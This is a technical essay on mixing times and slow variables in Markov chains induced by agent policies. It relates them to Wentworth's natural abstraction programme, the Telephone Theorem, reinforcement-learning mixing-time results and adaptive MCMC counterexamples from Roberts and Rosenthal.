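# Temporal distance in an agent's experience when policies and environments change

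## Time as a distance: mixing times and the variables that outlast them

In the simplest sense, the temporal distance between two moments in a process is the number of steps between them. That count alone is of little use. Twenty riffle shuffles remove almost all trace of a pack's original order, but a continent barely moves in twenty days. We usually want to know whether the later moment is nearly independent of the earlier one. The standard measure of this in probability theory is the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before a random process's state is nearly independent of where it started. Mathematicians developed this measure for processes whose rules stay fixed. An agent's experience rarely meets that condition, because it depends on how the agent acts, and both the agent and its environment may change.

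The measure matters for a theory of abstraction that John Wentworth has developed as part of research on AI alignment. An early essay in that programme, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, proposes that to abstract is to keep the information relevant to things "far away" and throw out the rest. An astronomer predicting the path of the sun can treat other stars as points, since only their total mass and centre of mass make a difference at that range. The natural abstraction hypothesis, as *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* formulates it, adds two empirical claims: for most physical systems the far-away information is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, and a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries. (Later work, including *Natural Latents* (2025), recasts abstraction as redundant information, which each of several parts of a system carries on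 its own.)

Stars are separated by distances in space, but many kinds of data, such as a text, a log of transactions or an agent's stream of observations, have no spatial layout. They do have an order, so steps in time are the natural candidate for distance. This fits the essay's definition, in which what counts as nearby depends on the application. In one of the essay's examples, people who draw samples from a long-running random simulation take them far apart in simulated time, so that one sample holds no information about the next. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, used the same notion of distance for text, music and DNA. They counted the positions between two symbols and measured how much one symbol revealed about the other.

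Measuring distance in time also removes an arbitrary choice. Erik, Leon and Lawrence point out in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's programme, that the abstraction extracted from a system depends on how one divides it into layers between "here" and "far away". In a process over time, the successive moments are the layers. But the snapshot of each moment must include everything that carries influence forward. If an agent writes a fact in a notebook and then stops thinking about it, the snapshot must include the notebook, or the fact will seem to disappear and later return without a cause.

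### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem concerns what survives a long sequence of such layers, and takes its name from the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M0, M1, M2 and so on be a Markov chain, meaning that each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Write I(M0; Mn) for the mutual information between the first variable and the nth, that is, the number of bits one saves in describing M0 by knowing Mn. It is zero when the two are independent. No link can recover what the link before it has lost, so

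I(M0; M1) ≥ I(M0; M2) ≥ I(M0; M3) ≥ … ≥ 0.

A decreasing sequence that cannot go below zero must converge, and the theorem is interesting because of what this implies.

*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* proves that two neighbouring links M1 and M2 carry the same amount of information about M0, I(M0; M1) = I(M0; M2), exactly when they lead to the same beliefs about M0. That is, P(M0 | m1) = P(M0 | m2) for every pair of values m1 and m2 that can occur together. Someone who already knows M1 learns nothing more about M0 from M2, because the chain reaches M2 only through M1. If M2 is just as informative as M1, then someone who knows M2 learns nothing more from M1 either. Beliefs based on both values are therefore the same as beliefs based on either one.

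Let fn(Mn) be the posterior distribution P(M0 | Mn). When no information about M0 is lost between links n and n+1, fn(Mn) equals fn+1(Mn+1) with probability 1, and this shared quantity contains all the information about M0 in either link. Wentworth called such an equality a deterministic constraint and concluded that, in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved by these constraints or completely lost.

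That conclusion is too strong, because the drops in information must shrink towards zero but none of them has to equal zero. In the formal version that Erik and colleagues prove, fn(Mn) converges in probability to a limiting random variable, and the constraint need not be deterministic at any finite link. They consider the theorem much narrower than Wentworth's summary of it.

For example, suppose a person starts in one of two rooms, each with probability 1/2. The person changes rooms with probability 0.01 at the first step, and this probability halves at every later step. For an observer who sees only the current room, the probability that it was also the starting room is 0.990 after one step, 0.985 after two, and about 0.980 after any large number. The posterior changes at every step, so the exact equality never holds, but about 0.86 of the original one bit of information about the starting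 room is never lost.

The sticking door also shows how general the theorem is. The precise version requires only jointly distributed variables that form a Markov chain. The transition matrix, the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step, may differ at every link, which makes the theorem useful for studying agents that learn or worlds that change.

The drawback of this generality comes from the definition of fn. A posterior over M0 depends on the prior over M0 and on every transition since, that is, on the joint distribution of the whole process. If the person is certain to start in the left-hand room, the mutual information is zero at every link and there is nothing to conserve, even though the door hasn't changed. What the process conserves therefore depends on the starting distribution as well as the building, and for an agent, the joint distribution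 also includes the agent's policy.

The theorem doesn't bound the size of what survives. A chain that copies its state perfectly from link to link conserves all of it, however large, and Erik and colleagues stress that low dimensionality remains an unproved part of the programme. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the levelling off takes. That requires a rate, and getting one usually means assuming a good deal more about the process.

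### From a policy to a mixing time

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities P(s'|s,a) of the next state s' given the current state s and the action a. (Most treatments add rewards, which make no difference to what follows.) A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, given what it has observed. The simplest kind looks only at the current state and never changes; it gives each action a probability π(a|s). Once such a policy is in place, one can average over the actions:

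Pπ(s'|s) = Σa π(a|s) P(s'|s,a).

The left-hand side no longer contains actions, so it describes an ordinary Markov chain on the states, called the induced chain, with transition matrix Pπ. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction to study agents that learn in one unending stream of experience, without resets.

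A stationary distribution is a distribution over states that one step of the chain leaves unchanged. A chain with finitely many states has exactly one, and approaches it from every starting point, if the chain can get from any state to any other (irreducibility) and is not locked into a cycle, such as visiting one set of states only at even steps (aperiodicity). Total variation distance measures how close the chain's current distribution is to the stationary one. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

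The mixing time is then the smallest number of steps t at which, whatever the starting state, the distribution over states lies within total variation 1/4 of the stationary distribution μ:

t_mix = min { t : max over s of d_TV( Pπ^t(·|s), μ ) ≤ 1/4 }.

The threshold of 1/4 is a convention, and its exact value matters little. After k mixing times the distance is at most 2^−k, so after ten it is below 0.001. The maximum over starting states matters more, because it makes the mixing time a worst-case measure. A small set of states from which convergence is slow can make the mixing time very long, even if the agent rarely visits them.

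### Two rooms

Take the two rooms again, this time with a door that does not deteriorate. The occupant changes room with probability 0.01 at every step, in either direction. By symmetry the stationary distribution gives each room probability 1/2. Let p be the probability that the occupant is in the left-hand room now. One step later it is

0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.98p + 0.01,

and subtracting 1/2 from this gives 0.98(p − 1/2). Each step therefore multiplies the excess over 1/2 by 0.98. An occupant who certainly starts on the left has an initial excess of 1/2, so after t steps the excess is 0.98^t/2. With only two states, this excess is also the total variation distance from stationarity. It is 0.2516 after 34 steps and 0.2465 after 35, and the mixing time is 35 steps.

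Each room also has a window side and a door side, and at every step the occupant switches sides with probability 0.3, independently of any change of room. The same calculation gives a multiplier of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the side. The table shows how information about the starting room and side persists when fair coins decide both.

| Steps | Probability of being in the starting room | Distance from stationarity (room only) | Bits retained about the starting room | Bits retained about the starting side |
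|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.490 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.409 | 0.56 | below 10^−8 |
| 35 | 0.747 | 0.247 | 0.18 | effectively none |
| 100 | 0.566 | 0.066 | 0.01 | effectively none |

After ten steps, the current state still contains more than half a bit of information about the starting room, but almost none about where in the room the occupant stood. Adding sides to the model leaves the mixing time of the whole chain at 35 steps, because the room takes longest to mix. The room is the slow variable, a function of the state that stays predictable from its past value long after the rest of the state has become unpredictable.

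In this chain, the useful summary exists between the time at which the side settles, a step or so, and the time at which the room does. "Far away" therefore shouldn't mean beyond the mixing time, with an abstraction defined as whatever remains, because very little remains by then. In the limit of infinitely many steps, the setting of the Telephone Theorem, the information about the starting room is zero and there is no abstraction to find. Erik and colleagues raise the same objection to the programme's reliance on infinite limits. The speed at which a gear turns is relevant to somebody standing a few feet from it but not to somebody in another galaxy, and likewise nobody would expect it to matter at the heat death of the universe. They argue that most abstractions people care about belong to finite distances.

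### Eigenvalues near 1

The multipliers 0.98 and 0.4 are eigenvalues of the transition matrix. More generally, a function φ of the state is an eigenfunction of the matrix with eigenvalue λ if its expected value one step from now is λ times its present value. Its expected value t steps from now is then λ^t times its present value. In the example, the function that equals +1 in the left-hand room and −1 in the right-hand one has eigenvalue 0.98, and the analogous function for the two sides has eigenvalue 0.4. A function with an eigenvalue close to 1 stays predictable for a long time, while one with an eigenvalue close to 0 becomes unpredictable within a few steps. The constant function has eigenvalue 1, but it is uninteresting because it has the same value in every state.

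A slow variable forces a long mixing time. If an irreducible and aperiodic chain has an eigenvalue λ other than 1, its mixing time is at least

(1/(1 − |λ|) − 1) · ln 2,

which for λ = 0.98 comes to just under 34 steps, close to the true figure of 35. The reverse inference is less safe. In a large chain, many quantities that each persist for a moderate time can together keep the distribution far from stationary, so a long mixing time does not by itself point to one slow variable.

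Lin and Tegmark connect these eigenvalues to mutual information, and so to the Telephone Theorem. They prove that for an irreducible and aperiodic chain with a fixed matrix, the mutual information between the states at two times falls exponentially towards zero. At long separations t, it is proportional to |λ2|^(2t), where λ2 is the eigenvalue of second-largest magnitude. If the chain is reducible or periodic, the information can instead level off at a positive constant. For example, if an occupant changes room at every step, the chain is periodic, and anyone who knows the current room and the number of steps can always work out the starting room.

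Prediction gives another reason to keep slow variables, besides the fact that they last. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues, 2023) looks for a compressed description H of the present state X that holds as little information as possible about X and as much as possible about the state a fixed interval later. A parameter β sets the weight of prediction relative to compression. At low β the best description is empty. As β rises, the description begins to include features of the state, and the paper shows that for Markov dynamics under strong compression, the feature kept is the dominant eigenfunction, the slowest non-trivial one. For the occupant of the two rooms, a description with space for only one feature would record the room and leave out the side. The result gives the abstraction essay's criterion, relevance far away,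 a definite mathematical form in the temporal case, although it relies on the state being Markovian.

People who simulate Markov chains to draw samples want short mixing times, and slow variables lengthen them. Erik and colleagues observe that researchers in the abstraction programme have the opposite interest, because they are looking for information that many parts of a system share, and such information is one cause of long mixing times.

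The wide gap between 0.98 and 0.4 in the rooms makes it easy to separate slow from fast. Schmitt and colleagues name climate and ecosystems among the cases where many overlapping timescales leave no such gap. Ranking by predictive value still makes sense in those cases, but "slow" becomes a matter of degree.

Dependence between raw observations can fade far more slowly at long range than any exponential. Lin and Tegmark found that mutual information fell roughly as a power of the distance between symbols in a human chromosome, a Bach partita, and English and French text. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) reports the same pattern for parts of speech in sentences, where a power law fitted better than an exponential (a reduced chi-squared of 0.26 against 0.98). A value of 0.98 is not bad enough to rule out the exponential, so the case for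 a power law rests largely on agreement with earlier measurements. A power law has no characteristic number of steps, so it gives no obvious cutoff between near and far. In principle, including the recent past in the state makes the process a Markov chain again, but Lin and Tegmark calculate that including the last 1,000 symbols of a four-letter alphabet would take about 10^602 parameters. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings is in a similar position, and a mixing time computed for the full state may be a poor guide to the stream it observes.

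### What the mixing time assumes

The figure of 35 steps rests on three assumptions, and for each of them there are agents that violate it.

One assumption is that the agent follows a single fixed policy. The induced chain exists only because π(a|s) is the same at every step. The probability of 0.01 may reflect the occupant's habits, the stiffness of the door, or both, and the matrix is the same in each case. If the agent learns, its policy changes, so averaging over its actions gives different matrices at different times, and no single matrix describes the whole run.

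The environment's dynamics must also be fixed, which they are not if the door wears out, the climate shifts, or the building's other occupants adapt to what the agent does. Then there may be no stationary distribution for the process to approach, although the effect of its starting state can still fade, a weaker property called merging. Sometimes the dynamics only appear to change. Riemer and colleagues note that a stationary environment will seem non-stationary to an agent that moves between tasks and cannot observe which task it is in.

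Finally, the chain must have a single long-run regime that it reaches from every start. Riemer and colleagues assume this for every policy that does not change over time, because optimal behaviour is otherwise hard to define. Agents that can do something irreversible easily break the assumption. If the occupant can lock the door permanently, the two rooms become separate regimes, each with its own stationary distribution. The distributions from the two starting points then never converge, so the mixing time is infinite. Which room the occupant is locked in remains exactly predictable at any distance in time, unlike any fact about the occupant whose mixing time was 35 steps.

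## One environment gives different mixing times under different policies

If the two rooms take 35 steps to mix because of the occupant's habits rather than a stiff door, we can learn little about the building from the mixing time.

A mixing time is a property of a Markov chain, and an MDP becomes a Markov chain only once a policy is fixed. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) notes that an MDP induces one chain for each stationary policy (a policy that stays the same over time). Each chain has its own mixing time, so a mixing time depends on both the environment and the policy. Riemer and colleagues likewise write that it is "not simply a property of the environment itself".

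Recent theoretical papers also write mixing time as a function of the policy. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) defines t_mix(π) for each policy π, then looks for one constant that works for all of them. Suttle, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Exponentially Fast Mixing in Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, index the mixing time by the policy's parameters and use the largest value that occurs during training.

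The argument shows only that the mixing time can depend on the policy. If every action had the same effect, all policies would induce the same chain. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) gives an example at the opposite extreme in an appendix. It has two states and two actions. One action always keeps the current state and the other always switches it, so the environment has no randomness. Suppose a policy picks the "stay" action with probability α in either state. Each step then multiplies the difference between the probability of being in a given state and 1/2 by 2α − 1. With α = 0.99 the multiplier is 0.98, and the chain is the same as in the two-room example, with a mixing time of 35 steps. With α = 1/2 the chain mixes in one step, and as α approaches 1 the mixing time grows without limit.

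Given the current state and action, the distribution of the next state depends only on the environment. The policy first affects the state after that, because it picks the action taken from the next state. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. Its one-step mixing condition concerns the environment alone, but over several steps the condition's constant generally depends on the policy.

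### Two switches

The policy can also determine which variable is slow, as a slightly larger example shows. An environment has two switches, x and y, each on or off, which makes four states. The agent has one action for each switch, which sets that switch by a fair coin toss and leaves the other unchanged.

Suppose a policy chooses x with a fixed probability p in every state, and y otherwise. A switch loses all trace of its previous value when the agent chooses it, and keeps its value when the agent chooses the other switch. The multiplier (eigenvalue) is therefore 1 − p for x and p for y. The stationary distribution gives each state probability 1/4, and after t steps the total variation distance from it is half the larger of (1 − p)^t and p^t.

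| Probability of choosing x | Multiplier for x | Multiplier for y | Mixing time | Slow variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 35 | y |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 35 | x |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | infinite | y, kept for ever |

The even policy reaches the threshold of 1/4 exactly after one step. Each switch still has its previous value with probability 3/4 at that point, so some information remains, but it fades quickly. An agent that always chooses x never changes y, so the chain splits into two regimes, one with y on and one with y off, and never mixes.

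The policies with p = 0.98 and p = 0.02 have the same mixing time and the same eigenvalues: 1, 0.98, 0.02 and 0, so no calculation from those numbers could tell them apart. But under p = 0.98, the state ten steps later contains 0.56 bits about the starting value of y and practically nothing about x, while under p = 0.02 the reverse is true. An agent that kept only what predicts its own distant future would therefore record y under the first policy and x under the second. This poses a difficulty for the hypothesis that many different minds will arrive at the same summaries, at least if "far away" means many steps later in each agent's own experience.

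Under any policy, information about whether the two switches agree is lost in one step. Each action randomises exactly one of them, so whether they agree afterwards is a fresh coin toss.

### Whether the optimal policy fixes the number

Riemer and colleagues suggest that one can assess the environment's own contribution to the mixing time only through extreme policies, such as the optimal one. The optimal policy would give each environment a standard, but it depends on the reward, and the switches have no reward until somebody adds one.

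Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step that begins with x on. One optimal policy chooses x while x is off, then chooses y once x is on, to leave x alone. Its mixing time is 2 steps. Now suppose the agent instead receives a reward of 1 each time it chooses x, whatever the result. The optimal policy always chooses x and never mixes. The switches and their transition probabilities are the same in both cases.

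Riemer and colleagues would exclude the policy that never mixes, because they assume that every stationary policy has a single long-run regime. They point out that adding a small constant ε to every transition probability and rescaling makes any problem meet this assumption, and changes each policy's average reward only by an amount of order ε. The mixing time becomes finite, but it is far more sensitive to the analyst's choice of ε. For the agent that always chooses x, the multiplier for y becomes 1/(1 + 4ε), so the mixing time is 174 steps with ε = 0.001 and 1,734 steps with ε = 0.0001.

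Several policies may be optimal for the same reward. When the agent earns 1 while x is on, a policy could respond to x being off by choosing x with probability 0.04 and y with probability 0.96. Eventually x would come on and stay on, so the long-run average reward would still be 1, the highest possible, but the mixing time would be 69 steps instead of 2. To handle such ties, *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2023) considers deterministic policies whose every action is best according to the optimality equation, and defines the optimal mixing time as the smallest mixing time among them, which is 2 here. This number is well defined, but it depends on the reward as well as the environment.

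Over a finite time, it is even less clear what makes a policy optimal. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, observe that one policy may eventually reach a remote, highly rewarding state while another earns more at first but less in the long run. They regard such policies as incomparable and instead require a learning algorithm to do nearly as well as the best policy that mixes within a given time.

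Kearns and Singh use a mixing time that depends only on rewards. The ε-return mixing time of a policy is the smallest T such that, from every starting state and for every T′ ≥ T, the expected average reward over T′ steps is within ε of the long-run average. They prove that this time is at most 3·T₀·R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the mean rewards and T₀ is a standard mixing time with a finer tolerance. It can be much shorter than the standard mixing time if the policy quickly settles into a set of states that all give the same reward, even if it moves slowly among them.

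The return mixing time depends on the reward as well as the environment and the policy, even when the goal isn't to find an optimal policy. In the two-switch example, suppose the agent chooses x with probability 0.98 and ε = 0.05. If the agent earns 1 at each step when x is on, the return mixing time is 11 steps. If it earns 1 when y is on, the return mixing time is 500 steps. The chain is the same in both cases, and its ordinary mixing time is 35 steps. The 500 exceeds the 35 because the average return includes the unrepresentative early steps, whose weight falls only in inverse proportion to the length of the run.

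### A log that combines two policies

The dependence on policy causes trouble when studying an environment through recorded data. Suppose a log contains two long runs of equal length from the agents that choose x with probability 0.98 and 0.02, respectively. An analyst who has only the sequences of states pools them and estimates one transition matrix by counting how often each state follows each other state.

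Both policies visit the four states equally often, so the pooled matrix is the unweighted average of their two matrices, which equals the matrix of the even policy. The analyst computes a mixing time of 1 from this matrix and finds no slow variable, although in each run one switch keeps its setting for 50 steps on average before the agent chooses it again.

The error shows up at longer intervals. The next table gives the correlation between a switch's setting and its setting some steps later. In the pooled data, this correlation is the same for x and y.

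| Steps apart | Correlation in the pooled log | Correlation the pooled matrix predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| 35 | 0.25 | below 10^−10 |

The two columns agree at one step, the only interval the analyst used to build the matrix, and diverge right after that. The pooled log is not a Markov chain on the switches alone, because the policy is a hidden variable that stays fixed within each run. The analyst could discover this by comparing predictions with data at several intervals, but would have to separate the runs to learn which switch persists, since x and y look equally persistent in the pooled data. If the log also records the actions, it is better to estimate P(s′|s,a) and compute the chain for whichever policy is of interest.

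Deep Q-learning, a common way to train agents with neural networks, also learns from stored data, drawing small batches of past transitions from a replay buffer. In *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) measured dependence over time along trajectories in three standard test environments, using one fixed, trained policy for each. Dependence faded fairly quickly in FrozenLake and LunarLander but much more slowly in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In training batches drawn in contiguous blocks, dependence fell off roughly exponentially with position in the batch, even for CartPole, so the batches alone would give a misleading idea of how long CartPole's past stays relevant. Halgryn and colleagues note that in practice the policy evolves while the buffer fills, so a real buffer is closer to the pooled log.

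### Mixing times in larger environments

Mixing time also depends on the environment. Riemer and colleagues argue that as environments grow, even the optimal policy must take longer to mix. They consider families of MDPs described by n parameters, such as the side lengths of a grid or the number of tasks, and enlarge an MDP by increasing some of these parameters at a steady rate. A family is scalable if some region of states keeps an interior as it grows, meaning that under the optimal policy the region's boundary has a lower long-run probability than the whole region. The boundary is the set of states from which the agent can leave the region in one step. Riemer and colleagues prove that every scalable MDP has a polynomial mixing time. In the proof, the optimal policy's mixing time grows at least in proportion to |S|^(1/n), where |S| is the number of states.

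The proof bounds the mixing time using the average length of the agent's visits to the region. The agent can leave only from the boundary, so an average visit lasts at least the region's long-run probability divided by the boundary's. By a standard result, the mixing time is at least a quarter of that length if the region's probability is at most 1/2. For larger regions, the proof uses a smaller region inside. When a region grows in all directions, its interior grows faster than its boundary. A square block of d × d cells has d² states but only about 4d on its edge, so the ratio grows like d, the square root of the number of states.

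That final step replaces a ratio of probabilities with a ratio of numbers of states, and the definition of a scalable MDP doesn't guarantee that the two ratios grow together. For example, suppose an occupant with no choice of action moves between a hall and many side rooms. At each step the occupant stays put with probability 1/2, and otherwise moves from a side room into the hall or from the hall into a side room picked at random. If the region is the hall and half the side rooms, its boundary is the hall alone, which has long-run probability 1/2, compared with 3/4 for the whole region. This satisfies the definition however many rooms there are, but the mixing time is 2 steps whether there are four side rooms or four million. The growth bound therefore needs a further assumption, roughly that the agent's time doesn't concentrate on the boundary. Large grids in which the agent moves one cell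 at a time can easily meet this assumption, as can long sequences of tasks.

Riemer and colleagues published the theorem in 2021 and 2022 with experiments on sequences of tasks. They joined seven Atari video games, including Breakout and Pong, into one environment. The agent plays one game for τ steps, then the environment moves it to another at random. At each switch, they loaded a high-performing pretrained policy for the new game. They built a similar sequence from five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which simulated bodies learn to run, hop or swim.

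Riemer and colleagues measured return mixing times, with the tolerance stated as a percentage of the long-run average reward. They tested ten random combinations each of two, four and six Atari games with τ fixed at 1,000, and the time to come within 10% grew linearly with the number of games. It also grew linearly with τ when they used all seven games and set τ to 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000. They then extrapolated to six tasks of 50 million steps each, a setting often used in earlier studies of continual learning, and estimated a mixing time of about 5 billion steps for a 10% error and 15 billion for 5%.

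The linear growth is good evidence that rare switches between tasks lengthen mixing, but the figures in billions are less certain because they extrapolate a trend measured at up to 30,000 steps per task to durations more than a thousand times as long. The estimates also use the rewards received during a long run instead of the expected rewards in the definition, so they include the time that chance variation takes to average out. They are averaged over starting states, whereas the definition takes the worst case. The design also limits what the experiment can show about the policy's contribution, because the experimenters set the switching times and no policy could change when the game switched.

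Later work has more often estimated mixing times for use in an algorithm than measured how they grow. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) uses a mixing time to calculate performance guarantees, and estimates it from the autocorrelation of rewards and state features. It keeps the largest estimate so far as training updates the policy, because too small a value can make the guarantees overconfident. In tests on HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo running task, raising a fixed value from 1 to 1,000 loosened the guarantees, but they remained useful even at large values. Han, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, avoid estimating a mixing time because it is hard to do from trajectories. Their theory instead uses the time until two runs first meet, when both start in the same state under different policies and their chance events are matched as closely as possible. This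 meeting time differs from a mixing time and depends on both policies and the environment.

Roger and colleagues come closest to varying the policy while holding the environment fixed. Their environment has two rooms of 5 × 5 cells joined by a short corridor, and an attempt to enter the corridor succeeds with a set probability. The learning algorithm pulls the agent's behaviour towards a reference policy, which acts at random everywhere except at the doorways, where the researchers raised the probability of trying to go through above its random level of 0.25.

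When attempts succeeded only 5% of the time, this change alone reduced the number of iterations needed for a given improvement in accuracy by a factor of 2.4. In a version of the algorithm that learns from a single stream of experience, it also cut the time needed to try every action in every state often enough by up to a factor of five. When attempts always succeeded, the same change made almost no difference to the number of iterations and tripled the time needed to try everything. These figures measure learning speed and coverage, not mixing times, though both depend on how readily the agent moves between the rooms. Because the same policy change helped in one environment and did harm in another, the results do not suggest that one could measure an environment's contribution once and then correct it for each policy by a fixed factor.

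## When the agent's own policy changes as it learns

A mixing time describes a single policy, but a learning agent uses many. Even if every policy the agent will ever use mixes within nine steps, the past may influence its experience for much longer. That influence can also fade when none of the agent's policies mix.

The clearest counterexamples come from statistics. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from a complicated target distribution by running a Markov chain that has the target as its stationary distribution. Adaptive versions also tune the chain as it runs, based on its samples so far. The tuning parameter plays the same role as a learner's policy, and statisticians need to know whether adjusting it prevents convergence to the target distribution.

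### Two fast policies that never forget in alternation

*Coupling and Ergodicity of Adaptive MCMC* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2005) gives an example with four states and two transition matrices. We can read it as an MDP with two actions, A and B, where always taking A produces one matrix and always taking B produces the other.

| From state | Under A, probabilities of moving to 1, 2, 3, 4 | Under B, probabilities of moving to 1, 2, 3, 4 |
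|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

Both matrices are irreducible and aperiodic, with the stationary distribution (2/7, 2/7, 2/7, 1/7). Under A, for instance, state 4 receives half of state 2's probability, or 1/7, and state 1 receives all of state 3's, or 2/7. The matrix for B is the matrix for A with labels 1 and 2 exchanged, so the two policies mix equally fast. From state 4, the slowest start, the total variation distance from stationarity is 0.32 after eight steps and 0.21 after nine, so the mixing time is nine steps for both policies.

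Now suppose a learner starts in state 1 and alternates between the two policies, beginning with A. Action A takes it to state 2 and action B takes it back to state 1, so it never sees states 3 and 4. It could leave states 1 and 2 only by taking A in state 2 or B in state 1, but the alternation always applies A in state 1 and B in state 2.

A learner that starts anywhere else and follows the same schedule is never in state 1 after an even number of steps. The current state at any even time therefore reveals whether the learner started in state 1. If the starting state is drawn from the stationary distribution, this amounts to 0.86 bits of information, which the process never loses. Under either policy alone, the information would fade away. Roberts and Rosenthal also prove that a schedule chosen independently of the state preserves a shared stationary distribution. Across many runs started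 from that distribution, the four states would therefore occur in the right proportions at every step, and an observer who checked only the proportions would not detect the retained information.

The timing of the switches matters as much as the policies. If the learner tossed a fair coin at each step to choose between A and B, the process would mix in three steps, faster than under either policy alone. If it kept each policy for nine steps before switching, each nine-step block would at least halve the distance between the distributions from any two starting states. The trap occurs only when the switches are frequent and synchronized with the process.

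### Two policies that never mix but forget in alternation

The two-switch example shows that the converse is false. An agent that always chooses the same switch never mixes. But if it chooses x at one step and y at the next, each switch has had a fresh coin toss, so after two steps each of the four states has probability exactly 1/4, whatever the starting state. Under the policy that picks a switch at random at each step, the total variation distance from uniform is still 0.125 after two steps, and it shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it.

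Statisticians deliberately switch between transition rules, called kernels, to explore a space that no single one of them could cover. In the "systematic-scan" scheme, which Roberts and Rosenthal list among the standard special cases of adaptive MCMC, each kernel may move only one coordinate of the state, and the program cycles through the coordinates.

Fast mixing under each separate policy is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for the combined process to forget its past. Forgetting also depends on the order of the policies and how long each one lasts.

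### Adaptation that reacts to the state

The alternating schedules don't depend on what happens to the agent, but a learner changes its policy in response to its experience. Roberts and Rosenthal's "One-Two" scheme shows how this can cause problems even when the rule for making changes seems sensible.

A program moves among four states in a row, numbered 1 to 4. The target distribution gives state 1 a small probability ε, state 2 a far smaller one, ε³, and splits the rest equally between states 3 and 4. At each step the program proposes a move to a random position within one stride of its current state, where the stride is either 1 or 2. It always accepts the move if the new state is at least as probable as the current one. Otherwise it accepts with probability equal to the new state's probability divided by the current state's. It always rejects proposals beyond the ends of the row. If the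 stride stays fixed at 1 or at 2, the resulting chain converges to the target. The adaptive rule sets the stride to 2 after an accepted move and to 1 after a rejected one. The reasoning is that rejections suggest the proposed moves are too large.

Only the longer stride can jump over state 2. From state 3, a stride of 2 takes the process into state 1 with a probability of order ε. The program will probably reject the next proposal, which reduces the stride to 1. With this shorter stride, half of the proposals from state 1 point off the end of the row. The other half point to state 2, and the program accepts them with probability ε³/ε = ε². The process therefore has only an ε²/2 chance of leaving state 1 at each step.

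With ε = 0.01, each stay in state 1 at the short stride lasts 20,000 steps on average. The target gives state 1 a probability of 1%, but the adaptive process spends about 95% of its time there. As ε shrinks, that share approaches 100%.

Adding the stride to the state, a general technique, gives an ordinary Markov chain with a fixed matrix. Unlike in the alternating example, the effect of the starting state therefore eventually fades and the process settles down, but into a distribution that neither stride would produce alone. Someone who knew how every setting behaves in the long run would still predict the adaptive process's long-run behaviour wrongly.

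### When adaptation dies away

Roberts and Rosenthal's Theorem 5 gives conditions under which adaptation does no harm. Every setting γ must have the same stationary distribution π, and two further conditions must hold:

- **Simultaneous uniform ergodicity.** For every ε > 0 there is a number of steps N after which the chain is within total variation ε of π, from every starting state and under every fixed setting.
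- **Diminishing adaptation.** Let Dn be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the next-state distributions under the settings at times n and n + 1. Then Dn must tend to zero in probability.

The distribution of the adaptive process then converges to π from every starting state and every initial setting. With finitely many states and settings, the uniformity condition holds if the process converges under each fixed setting.

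The proof is a coupling argument: it runs two processes on shared random draws so that they agree as often as possible. For a small ε, it takes N from the uniformity condition and chooses a late time K. At time K − N, it starts a second copy of the process from the current state, with the setting frozen at its current value. Because adaptation has almost died away by then, each change of setting over the next N steps is smaller than ε/N², except with probability at most ε. The adaptive process and the frozen copy therefore have next-step distributions within ε/N of each other throughout those steps, so they separate with probability at most ε/N at each step, or ε in total. The frozen copy has had N steps to converge, so it is within ε of π. Adding the three errors puts the adaptive process within 3ε of π at time K.

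Alternating between A and B violates the second condition as badly as possible, because from state 1 the two actions never lead to the same place, so Dn equals 1 at every step. The One-Two scheme violates it too, but the process converges to the target if the program changes the stride only with a probability p(n) that tends to zero. The total amount of adaptation may still be infinite, and the setting need not converge. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because alternating between the two switches also violates them and the process still forgets.

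Roberts and Rosenthal relax the uniformity condition later in the same paper. The weaker condition, called containment, requires only that the time to converge from the current state and setting stays bounded in probability as the run goes on (Brown and Rosenthal, 2024, *Weak convergence of adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo*).

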